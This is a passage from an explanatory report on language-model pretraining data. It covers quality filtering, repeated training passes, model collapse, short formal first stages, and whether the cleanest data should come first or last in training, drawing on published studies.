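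None of these classifiers checks whether a page is correct, so a clear, friendly explanation that gets the science wrong could score higher than an accurate but terse list of corrections. The gains also partly reflect the choice of test, since text that resembles school material ought to help most on school exams.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that the DCLM filter tends to select pages with many copies elsewhere on the web. They kept one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates, which discarded over 96% of the documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these documents averaged 45.8 on 22 tasks, compared with 44.4 for one trained on a random sample of the same size, though it did slightly worse on MMLU (40.0 against 42.2). How often people copy a page is apparently a fair guide to its value as training data,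 though it is unrelated to the page's formal validity.

Filtering helps less when the text is already fairly clean. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that removing duplicates and text that another language model predicted poorly helped mainly on noisy data sets.

Newer corpora rely less on a single quality cutoff. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, released at the end of 2024, combines several classifiers and has a language model rewrite some pages. According to its developers, models trained on it match those trained on DCLM on MMLU, and it contains four times as many distinct tokens of real text. For *InfoLaw* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues removed near-duplicates from 15 trillion tokens of English web text, which left 3.7 trillion. They sorted the documents into six quality bands by the average score of two classifiers, then varied how much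 of the training data came from each band. This approach lets developers choose how often to use a page, including not at all.

### Ten passes over a tenth of the text

Filtering leaves less data to train on. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and enough computing power to train on a trillion. A filter that keeps the best 10% leaves 100 billion, so the model must go through them ten times to use the same computing power. Whether filtering gives a better model depends on how much the model learns from repeated tokens.

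Muennighoff and colleagues proposed the best-known formula, based on about 400 training runs. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the data are worth as much as

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is a constant of about 15. With U at 100 billion and R at 9, this gives roughly 780 billion. On this estimate the filter costs the developer about 22% of the data's value, and it pays if the better text makes up for that. A few passes cost almost nothing. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

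The formula has a flaw that matters for heavy filtering. D′ can level off but never fall, so more passes can never appear to do harm. In reality they can, because a model begins to memorise its training text at the expense of general patterns. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty:

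L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + P·R·N/U.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the next two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data. The last term is the loss added by repeating data, with P fitted to experiments. It grows with model size, so ten passes over 100 billion tokens add ten times as much loss for a 10-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter model.

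They tested a more flexible version of this law by training the models it favoured. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, a rule that ignores repetition gives a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. The 2023 law gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, which reached 19.3. The new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reached 17.7, the lowest and therefore best of the three.

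Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After that the value fell, and the number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24.

The extra loss compared with fresh data was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte (another scale for held-out loss), where z is the number of extra passes times N/U. For the developer with a trillion tokens and a 10% filter, these formulas give the following results.

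| Model size | Training tokens per parameter | Passes at which repeats are worth half | Extra loss from ten passes (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 200 | 9.6 | 0.009 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 8.2 | 0.018 |
| 50 billion | 20 | 5.5 | 0.10 |

For the model with 10 billion parameters, ten passes are past the halfway point, so the 100 billion filtered tokens would be worth less than 550 billion fresh ones. That is well below the 780 billion that the older formula gives. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest model behind the formulas had 361 million parameters. But their direction fits with *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of linear regression with some tests on language models. It also concludes that the number of passes that are nearly as good as fresh data is not fixed at four and depends on the size and distribution of the data.

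These formulas estimate the harm from repeating text but not the benefit of using better text. Fang and colleagues measured both effects together in a setting almost identical to the example. DCLM's filtered text is the best tenth of a larger collection called RefinedWeb, so they compared ten passes over the filtered text with one pass over the whole collection. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens.

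The filtered text gave the better model only when weight decay was doubled. This setting pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. Ten passes over the filtered text gave an average score of 0.489 on 22 tasks at the usual weight decay and 0.523 at twice that. A single pass over ten times as much text of DCLM quality would have scored 0.550, but a developer with a fixed supply of web pages does not have that option. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when computing power far outstrips the supply of text, because repeating the larger collection a few times would then be better than repeating the smaller one dozens of times.

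*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for models that match images with captions, finding that the filter should be more lenient when the model will train for longer.

Liu and colleagues show that a filter can be too strict. One of their mixtures took 80% of its tokens from the top 5% of documents, which meant repeating those documents about 16 times. Another took 48% from them and repeated them about 10 times. The two models did equally well at first, but the one trained on the stricter mixture improved more slowly later and ended with a worse loss. The researchers then used their formula to search for the best mixture for a model of 2.5 billion parameters. It drew 50% from the top 5% of documents, 49% from the next 15% and 1% from the band below. This mixture left most of the corpus unused, but it was not the purest one available.

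Selecting only formally validated text is far stricter. Mathlib has about 120 million tokens by a generous estimate, so filling a trillion-token budget would take more than 8,000 passes over it. Chai and Xiong also found that repetition is more harmful when the text is easy to predict, which may make it a particular problem for proofs and code. Generated problems avoid exact repetition, but a generator with a few hundred templates would still repeat its patterns.

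There is also some evidence that deliberately corrupting the input helps when text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that hides random parts of the input while the model trains on repeated text. Adding this method to strong weight decay lowered held-out loss in models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Hiding parts of the input probably makes it harder for the model to memorise whole passages. A developer who insisted on flawless inputs could not use this method.

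### Text written by models

A developer who runs out of good pages can have a language model write more. This risks model collapse, in which each model trains on the previous model's output and the text gradually loses its variety. Ru and colleagues contrast this collapse with the mild effect of random noise.

When each model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new documents, it cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model after it. Real corpora are much larger, but many facts in them appear only once or twice. Each model also adds its own mistakes to the text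 that the next one trains on.

Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in language models in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). Loss on real text rose over successive generations, though much less when they kept a tenth of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied adding model-written text to the old data instead of replacing it. In their mathematical model, error then stays below a fixed limit over any number of generations, whereas it keeps growing if the old data is replaced. The existing web remains when models add text to it, so the worst case looks avoidable.

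Checking the new text helps further, even with an imperfect verifier. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A verifier that accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones keeps 665 right and 60 wrong answers, which raises the share of right answers from 70% to about 92%. If the next model is right as often as its training data and the verifier's mistakes are random, a second round raises the share to about 98%.

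Feng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) with two tasks, calculating a property of matrices and summarising news. In both, training on unchecked model output made performance worse, and using an imperfect verifier to select the output prevented this. The result supports the weaker claim that checking is useful, since it shows that a developer can gain a lot from a verifier that still lets errors through.

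The calculation is too optimistic if the verifier always misses the same kind of mistake. Suppose the 60 wrong answers it accepted all contain the same error, which it cannot detect. The next model then makes that error in about 8% of its answers, and the verifier accepts all of these answers while still rejecting 5% of the right ones. After the second round, the share of right answers is about 91%, slightly lower than after the first. Yi and colleagues reach a similar result in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). In their analysis of linear regression, retraining on verified data improves the model at first, but the model eventually converges on whatever the verifier favours, including its biases.

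A verifier can also make the data less varied by rejecting valid work, as the LeanPRM checks apparently did with some sound proofs. If a checker rejects unusual but valid arguments more often than familiar ones, repeated filtering would make those arguments rarer. If no new document mentions the rare disease, checking the documents will not restore it, and the developer would have to return to the original text.

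## Does a short first stage on formal data help a model learn from noisy text?

Developers who cannot remove all the noise from their text could try to prepare the model for it. Several research groups have trained a model briefly on strings generated by a simple program, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary web text. This is the closest published test of the idea that validated data should come first, though only a partial one. The first stage seems to work best when it makes up at most a few per cent of training. Most of the experiments measure prediction error or grammar in small models.

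### Brackets that nest and brackets that cross

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) uses four formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Three belong to the Dyck family of balanced brackets. The simplest has one type of bracket, as in `((()))`. Nested Dyck has several types, and the bracket that opened last must close first, as in `([{}])`. Shuffled Dyck lets the types cross, as in `([{])}`, as long as every bracket eventually closes. The fourth consists of strings that repeat themselves, as in `123123`.

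A model must keep track of every open bracket, however long ago it opened, to predict which brackets can close next. Ordinary sentences require similar tracking. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. Links between words can also cross each other, as they do in Swiss German, but this is rarer.

Hu and colleagues predicted that a useful language would have this kind of structure and would also suit the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Shuffled Dyck suits the transformer better than nested Dyck because a reader can check a shuffled string just by counting the open brackets of each type. Checking a nested string also requires remembering their order, so if the string begins with 100 opening brackets, the reader needs the exact order of all 100.

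### A head start on web text

The researchers trained models of 160 million parameters on about 665 million tokens of web text. For each formal language, they tried first stages of 500 to 4,000 steps and reported the best-performing length. For the control models, the first stage was 500 steps on random strings or extra web text.

| First stage | Held-out loss on web text | Steps of web text that one first-stage step replaces |
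|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – |
| One type of bracket | 3.760 | 3.01 |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| Shuffled brackets | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| Repeated strings | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Web text | 3.754 | 6.65 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | −6.60 |

The last column gives the substitution rate, the number of ordinary training steps that each formal step replaces. In an example from Hu and colleagues, 10,000 steps of web text lead to the same loss as 500 steps of a formal language followed by 6,000 steps of web text. The 500 formal steps replace 4,000 ordinary ones, so the rate is 8, and the whole run is 35% shorter. A negative rate means that the model needed more ordinary steps after the formal stage than it would have needed without it.

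Shuffled brackets gave the lowest loss, and nested brackets gave slightly higher loss. Random strings made the model worse. Repeated strings did not help at any length, although they all followed their rule. Loss was lowest after 500 steps of shuffled brackets or about 1,000 of nested ones, and it rose again with longer first stages. "Validated data first" would therefore be bad advice if a developer took it to mean a long first stage.

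An extra stage of web text achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in loss that shuffled brackets did, and its substitution rate of 6.65 was nearly as high, which complicates the case for brackets. A step of web text in the first stage should be worth about one step in the second, so the high rate probably comes from the two-stage schedule. The learning rate climbs gradually at the start of each stage, so these models had two warmups and the baseline had one. Random strings had the same schedule and did harm, so the extra warmup apparently helps only if the first stage contains something to learn.

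BLiMP tests grammatical judgement with pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence, here the first, the higher probability. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 71.8% with a first stage on shuffled brackets, while extra web text left it at 71.0%. The baseline figure has a reported margin of 1.1 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. On some kinds of sentence, the model with no first stage did better.

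The savings were larger at 1 billion parameters. With about 30 million tokens of shuffled brackets, the model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer, and each formal token replaced about 17 ordinary ones. But a head start matters more in a short run, and 1.63 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 20 billion, and commercial models often train on far more.

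### What the first stage leaves behind

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the processing of the current one. After the bracket stage, Hu and colleagues searched for the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on web text and switched off the other half of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. The reduced model predicted web text and judged grammar better than models that kept a random half of their heads, and better than a model that kept only the heads that had mattered least for brackets. The model evidently still relied heavily on the bracket heads for English, though the full model did better than any of the reduced ones.

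This supports the premise that early learning lasts, but its lasting effects can also be harmful, as Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining*. They trained very small, two-layer models on one kind of generated data and then on a simple task. At sorting ten numbers, models with no first stage averaged 82.7%, and those that began with nested brackets of eight types averaged 98.7%. Models that began by reversing sequences averaged only 16.7%, and those that began by copying them averaged 19.9%. A program had computed every answer in the reversing and copying data, so mistakes in the data cannot explain the low scores.

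In another task, the model had to look up one item in a list of 30 pairs. Models first trained on copying scored 18.8% on average. When the researchers kept only the attention layers from the copying stage and reset the other layers to random values, the average rose to 99.0%. The other layers had apparently learned something about copying that interfered with the new task.

It is hard to predict which kind of data will improve which skill. An earlier paper on the same kinds of data, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), does not explain at a basic level why a given kind helps a given skill. For now, a developer would have to test each kind to find out.

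### Noisy web text

The noise studies in the previous section had no first stage. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) added one in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* and tested whether it makes a model more robust to noisy pretraining data. For the first stage, they tried shuffled brackets, random tokens, clean web text and a source of their own.

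That source was 1,000 untrained recurrent networks with random parameters. A recurrent network produces one token at a time and updates an internal state after each one, so earlier tokens influence later ones. The networks' output looks like gibberish, but it contains regularities that a model can learn.

After the first stage, each model trained on corrupted web text. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced a share of the training sequences entirely with random tokens. In other experiments, they scrambled the order of tokens within blocks of 32 or overwrote stretches of 5 to 20 tokens with random ones. The table gives the loss on clean held-out text for 160-million-parameter models, averaged over three runs.

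| First stage | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.627 | 3.659 | 3.719 | 3.818 |
| Random tokens | 3.621 | 3.654 | 3.710 | 3.792 |
| Shuffled brackets | 3.619 | 3.645 | 3.703 | 3.798 |
| Clean web text | 3.613 | 3.635 | 3.703 | 3.786 |
| Recurrent networks | 3.603 | 3.628 | 3.681 | 3.761 |

The recurrent networks gave the lowest loss at every level of noise. Compared with no first stage, they lowered loss by 0.024 with no noise and by 0.057 with 50% noise. They also helped with the other two kinds of corruption. Clean web text matched or beat the brackets throughout, and at 50% noise the brackets did slightly worse than random tokens.

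At 1 billion parameters, the first stage used 65 million tokens and the noise levels went up to 15%. The recurrent networks lowered the loss by 0.10 to 0.15. At 15% noise, the model reached the baseline's final loss with 49% fewer tokens of web text, or about 45% fewer tokens counting the first stage. An equally long first stage of clean web text lowered the loss only marginally.

At this size, a first stage on brackets worked much better than one on clean web text when models were tested on predicting the last word of a passage. At 15% noise, perplexity was 159.7 with no first stage, 159.9 after clean web text, 107.4 after brackets and 94.2 after the recurrent networks. The differences were much smaller on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where accuracy was 61.6% with no first stage, 62.3% after clean web text and 63.2% after either brackets or the recurrent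 networks.

The clean-text control is the most literal small-scale version of "clean data first". At 160 million parameters, it produced about 40% to 80% of the improvement that the recurrent networks did, and at 1 billion it produced little. These first stages were only 4% or 5% as long as the main run, so they don't show how best to order clean and messy text over a whole training run.

### Protection from noise, or just a head start?

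It is less clear that the first stage protects specifically against noise. Replacing half of the sequences with random tokens also halves the amount of real text, and a head start helps a model more when it has learned less. This could explain why the gains grew with the noise.

Longer runs by Guo and colleagues allow a rough comparison between models trained on similar amounts of real text. A model that trains for 20,000 steps at 50% noise gets as much real text as one that trains for 10,000 steps with no noise. The recurrent-network stage lowered the loss of the noisy run by 0.031 and that of the clean run by 0.024, so noise made little difference to the benefit. Without a first stage, the noisy run had a loss of 3.656 and the clean run 3.627, so the noise itself did little damage, as Ru and colleagues also found. In the 1-billion-parameter models, at least two-thirds of the largest gain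 was present without noise.

A test on naturally poor text gives somewhat better evidence of protection. The researchers used a separate language model to rank documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, by how well it predicted them. They trained models on either the best-predicted third or the worst-predicted third, which included bank-branch directories and casino listings. The recurrent-network stage lowered the loss in both cases, and more so with the poor text. The bracket stage had little effect. Both sets contained about 660 million tokens, so a difference in quantity cannot explain the larger improvement on poor text, but models may simply learn less per token from poor pages.

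Guo and colleagues also tested how the models process noise by corrupting some tokens in held-out text and measuring the share of each corrupted token's attention that went to earlier corrupted tokens. A high share suggests that the model is using noise to predict noise, which cannot help when the noise is random.

When training on web text began, the share of attention going from noise to noise was higher in models with a first stage than in models without one, which suggests that the first stage had not itself taught them to disregard noise. Within the first 2,000 steps of noisy training, the share dropped below that of models with no first stage, where it increased, and it stayed lower. The difference was mostly in the later layers and was larger in models trained on more noise. The researchers did not alter the attention directly to see whether the loss changed, so this is a correlation.

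The model showed no tolerance for noise after the first stage and developed it only while training on messy data. The first stage seems to have changed how the model learned from noise. This matters for the strict claim, because a model that never trained on noise might never develop the tolerance.

### Structure or validity?

These experiments suggest that any benefit of a formal first stage comes more from the data's learnable structure than from its lack of mistakes, which someone who favours validated data would credit.

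Sequences generated by recurrent networks show most clearly that data can help without being formally valid. At every step, a network gives some probability to every token in the vocabulary, so any sequence is possible and a validity checker would have nothing to reject. Yet these sequences beat well-formed brackets at every noise level. Validity is not sufficient either, since repeated strings slightly raised the loss in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, and flawless reversals ruined sorting in those by Jiang and colleagues.

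Whether a bracket string is valid depends on the specification. A JSON parser would reject `([{])}` because JSON requires brackets to nest. Most shuffled strings are invalid by that standard, but a model trained on them did at least as well as one trained on nested strings.

Many of the shuffled strings also broke the rule that every bracket must close. The generator published by Hu and colleagues stops at 2,048 tokens, whether or not every bracket has closed. At its default settings, the number of open brackets varies randomly between 0 and 16, so about 94% of the strings end with at least one bracket open and would fail a strict check. Hu and colleagues note that truncation can make strings invalid but say that it caused no problem in practice. Jiang and colleagues say the same of their truncated strings.

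Removing the structure from the first-stage data eliminated most or all of the benefit. Guo and colleagues made imitations of the recurrent-network sequences that reproduced the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but had no patterns over longer ranges. The imitations improved the loss by at most 0.014, compared with 0.026 to 0.052 for the real sequences. Hu and colleagues found that similar imitations of shuffled brackets were worse than the real strings. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within their generated sequences, and accuracy on the lookup task fell from 98.3% to 10.3%, about the same as with no first stage.

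The structure also has to be simple enough to learn and varied enough to be generally useful. Guo and colleagues generated training data with recurrent networks. Networks with an internal state of 16 to 64 numbers worked best, and most of the benefit disappeared at 512 or more. Data from only one or ten networks helped little, and the benefit appeared at about 100 networks. A model trained on the output of a single network may learn little beyond that network's quirks.

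Richer structure may also explain why the logical derivations used by Cheng and colleagues led to better language skills than brackets did. A derivation requires the model to track variables, relations and several premises at once, while a bracket string only requires it to track which brackets are open.

These results don't show that mistakes are harmless. The controls with shuffled tokens or imitated frequencies destroy nearly all the structure, rather than leaving it intact and making a few items wrong. The truncated bracket strings are incomplete but contain no wrong steps. A direct test would replace a closing bracket with one of the wrong type in, say, 1%, 5% and 20% of strings, then train every model on the same web text.

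### How long the advantage lasts

Jiang and colleagues ran some of the larger tests. They first taught a model of 1.3 billion parameters to combine two sequences and drop the duplicates, then trained it on 6.6 billion tokens of web text. It reached a perplexity of 27.3, compared with 28.8 without the first stage. On computer code, the first stage lowered perplexity from 3.45 to 3.36. With 82 million generated tokens in the first stage, the model could match the baseline after training on 66% of the web text or 75% of the code. In smaller models, as few as 2 to 4 million generated tokens were enough to beat standard pretraining, and adding more did not always help.

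The advantage seems to shrink as training continues. When Guo and colleagues doubled the length of the main run, the gain from the recurrent networks fell from 0.057 to 0.031 at 50% noise, but only from 0.024 to 0.021 with no noise. Hu and colleagues report an improvement in loss for shuffled brackets that amounts to a drop of about 4% in perplexity, after less than a billion tokens of web text. Cheng and colleagues found a drop of just under 1% for both brackets and derivations after roughly 100 billion tokens. These last two studies used different models and text, so the comparison between them is only rough.

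The pattern is the same for grammar. All four of Cheng and colleagues' models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens, then levelled off at similar scores. The early gain was therefore mostly in how quickly the models learned to judge grammar.

The advantage lasted on some other skills. The model that began with derivations reached an average of 80% on the 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model with no first stage, and it was still ahead at the end. When the researchers removed 40% of the parameters, its score fell by 14%, compared with 25% for the model with no first stage. The model that began with sorting and similar operations lost 32%, so a first stage can also make a model more fragile. Each of these results comes from a single full training run per method.

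There is less evidence about what happens after pretraining. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code completion and found that a first stage raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62.1%. They also report gains on other tasks, but the model with a first stage scored slightly lower on at least two of the nine language tasks in the GLUE benchmark (68.9 against 69.1, and 69.6 against 70.8). Without fine-tuning, a first stage raised scores on a commonsense reasoning test from 27.6% to 28.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Cheng and colleagues did not test their models after fine-tuning.

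None of these studies trained an agent to carry out long tasks, planted a mistake midway through its work or repeated a task to measure consistency. The noise experiments measured how well models learn from messy text but tested them on clean text, so they don't show whether a model can handle messy input while it works, as an agent must. A model could learn efficiently from a corpus full of broken pages and still fail to notice a missing comma in a user's configuration file.

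## Should the cleanest data come first or last?

The formal first stages took up only a few per cent of training, which leaves open how a developer should order the rest of the text. Under the strict claim, the cleanest data comes first. Most developers of large models instead save their best data for midtraining, the last part of pretraining. Experiments mostly support this order, but the best place for this data depends on the learning rate, and very few researchers have sorted data by whether it is correct.

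### Easy, clean or general?

The idea of starting simple is much older than today's language models. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, some simple and others with clauses inside clauses. The network failed when it trained on the full mixture from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones, or when he kept the full mixture but initially limited the network's memory to a few words. In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut disputed this finding. Their networks learned similar grammars at least as well when complex sentences were included from the start.

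Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea of training on easier examples first its current name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one experiment, they trained a network on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes. In another, they trained a simple classifier only on points that lay on the correct side of the ideal boundary between two classes. Its error rate was about 16%, compared with 17% for a classifier trained on random points. They called the excluded points difficult, but these points were noise, since even a perfect classifier would get them wrong. Later work has also had trouble separating easy data from clean data.

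Researchers now use "curriculum" for orders that run from easy to hard, from clean to noisy, or from general to specialised. These can conflict. A developer who starts with validated data would train on a Lean proof of an advanced theorem before a transcript of a toddler's error-filled speech. That order runs from clean to noisy, but also from hard to easy and from specialised to general. Elman's result does not support starting with validated data, because all his sentences were grammatical and he varied only their complexity.

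### Starting with easy examples

In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained thousands of image classifiers on datasets that grew during training. Some runs added the easiest images first, some added the hardest first, and some added images in random order. With ordinary data and enough training time, the order made almost no difference. Easy-first order helped when training time was short or many images had wrong labels, but hard-first order did not.

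The result with wrong labels is probably the best evidence for putting the cleanest data first. Wrongly labelled images are hard for networks to learn, so the easy-first order was also roughly a clean-first order. But images added later get fewer passes, so some of the benefit may come from training less on wrong labels, which a filter could achieve without any particular order.

Training small language models on easy text first has a poor record. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge, who train models on only 10 or 100 million words, have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or source, for example by putting speech to children before Wikipedia. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma et al., 2025) reports that such fixed orderings brought no consistent improvement in the 2024 competition.

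To measure difficulty, Schoenegger and colleagues trained a model on documents in random order and scored each one by how closely its effect on the parameters resembled the average effect of all documents. They then trained new models on 10 million words arranged by this score. The largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, a type of model that fills in missing words, and 4.62 points for a small Llama model.

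These gains are weak evidence about which data should come first. Sorting from low to high scores did no better overall than sorting from high to low. The researchers suggest that sorting may help by placing similar documents in the same batch. They attribute the 12.42-point gain to a variant that discarded the lowest-scoring half of the documents in each pass, so that figure includes an effect of filtering. RoBERTa also had plenty of room to improve. In random order it scored 46.6% on that data set, 7.5 points below the Llama model, and simply ordering the data by source raised its score by 11.77 points. The researchers ran each combination of model, data set and order only once.

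In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent benefit in ordinary pretraining. They trained 500-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, sorted by measures such as length, readability and variety of vocabulary. In the better set-ups, models trained on sorted text reached or nearly reached the shuffled baseline's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps.

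An easy-first order might work only because it postpones bad text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that an easy-first model had trained on before reaching its best score, shuffled it and trained another model on it. This second model beat a baseline trained on a random sample, so selecting the text helped. But it did worse than the first model, which had trained on the same text in order, so the order helped too.

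The advantage also lasted through further training. The researchers trained the model on 10 billion tokens sorted by variety of vocabulary, with the most repetitive text first, and then on 10 billion shuffled tokens. Its best score was 2.6% higher than that of a baseline trained on the same text in random order. The gain was 3.5% when the model switched to shuffled text before finishing the sorted text, though this version also skipped some of the hardest documents. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the gain was still about 3.1%.

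This gives some support to the idea that early learning lasts, but the models were weak. One trained on 10 billion tokens scored 49% on a two-choice test, where guessing would give 50%. The learning rate also stayed constant, unlike in most commercial training.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for longer, on 300 billion tokens. They used models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a standard family for research. They sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs, and compared each order with a random one.

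Sorting made training more stable in models of up to 160 million parameters. When the text was in random order, these models' output layers came to rely on too few of their dimensions late in training, and their loss began to rise. Sorted text largely prevented this. The difference had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri do not claim a lasting advantage at 1 billion. The direction of sorting mattered in a small model, where reversing the verb order removed most of the gain in accuracy.

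Sorting by word frequency also changed the order of subjects, putting more computer code and programming questions early and more general web text late. This makes it an accidental test of starting with formal text. On grammar questions about phrases such as "at least", models trained in this order scored about 14 points lower on average than models trained in random order. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the models got too little ordinary language early on. The code had not passed any checker, so this is only indirect evidence about starting with validated data, but it shows that putting formal text first can make a model worse at some tasks.

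### Why a bad start might last

If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the child may never see well through that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for a similar effect in image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019). They trained networks on blurred images, then switched to sharp ones and continued for many more passes. If the blur lasted too long, accuracy was permanently lower than that of a network trained only on sharp images. The same blur did much less harm later in training. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a decaying one could not fully explain it.

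The researchers also measured how sensitive a network's output was to small changes in its connections. This sensitivity rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, and networks were most vulnerable to blur around the peak. Apparently, a network forms the features it will use while it is still easy to change, and later training mostly adjusts them.

This supports the premise that early learning lasts, but not the premise that invalid examples do the lasting damage. Networks trained first on upside-down images or consistently swapped labels recovered after the switch to normal data. Training on random noise also did less lasting harm than training on blurred images, which had correct labels but lacked detail. A corpus of generated proofs and equations could have a similar weakness, since every item would be valid but most of what an agent needs to learn about would be missing.

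Ash and Adams found another disadvantage of a narrow start in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020). They trained image classifiers on half of a data set and then on all of it. These classifiers did worse on new images than classifiers trained on the full set from scratch, although both kinds learned their training images almost perfectly. The first half was no less accurate than the second, so errors in the data did not cause the gap. Shrinking the parameters and adding a little random noise to them before the second stage removed most of the gap. A developer who made many passes over a small validated set might have the same problem.

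It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. The image networks made many passes over a small data set, while a language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times.

### Why early data fade

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measures a finished language model's loss on each of its training batches, in their original order, to see how much of the data the model retains. The loss on early batches was about as high as on text the model had never trained on, but it was lower on some later batches. The paper examines 600 of these loss curves, from models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

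Part of the explanation is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at every step. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates. The update at step i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) · (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − η_Tλ),

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at that step, λ is the strength of weight decay and T is the last step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks all earlier contributions by 0.003%. After 100,000 steps, the first update has only about 5% of the weight of the last. Bergsma and colleagues found that early updates fade even faster than this formula implies, probably because corrections that suited the early model no longer suit the later one.

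A model can forget a batch but still keep the rules it learned from it. For example, it may learn from a thousand early documents that verbs agree with their subjects, then forget the wording of every document but keep the rule. Early updates also change the model that all later updates start from. The formula leaves out these indirect effects, which probably caused the lasting harm from blurred images.

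Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, come closest to a theory of clean and noisy data. They study a simplified learner that adjusts the weights of fixed features. Low-quality data have the right answers plus a lot of random error, and high-quality data have the right answers plus a little. At the end of a training run of length T, the avoidable error is roughly proportional to

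T⁻ˢ + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt.

The first term is what the learner has not yet learned, and it shrinks with more training at a rate set by s. The second term adds up the harm from noise, where σ²(t) is the amount of noise in the data at time t, b(t) is the batch size (the number of examples used for each update), and K is a memory function that gives older noise less weight. In one of the paper's examples, K(u) = (u + 1)^−1.5, so noise 1,000 units of time before the end has about 0.1% of the effect of noise 10 units before the end.

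With a constant batch size, it is therefore best to use the noisy data first and the clean data last. The order can stop mattering if the batch size grows optimally towards the end of training, because larger batches average out the late noise.

The theory makes two assumptions that an advocate of starting with validated data would reject. It assumes that errors are random and cancel out on average, so the learner never encounters a false rule. It also assumes that the learner's features are fixed, so a bad start cannot leave it with bad ones, which rules out critical periods. The theory therefore supports putting the cleanest data last only when errors are random.

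### Saving the best data for last

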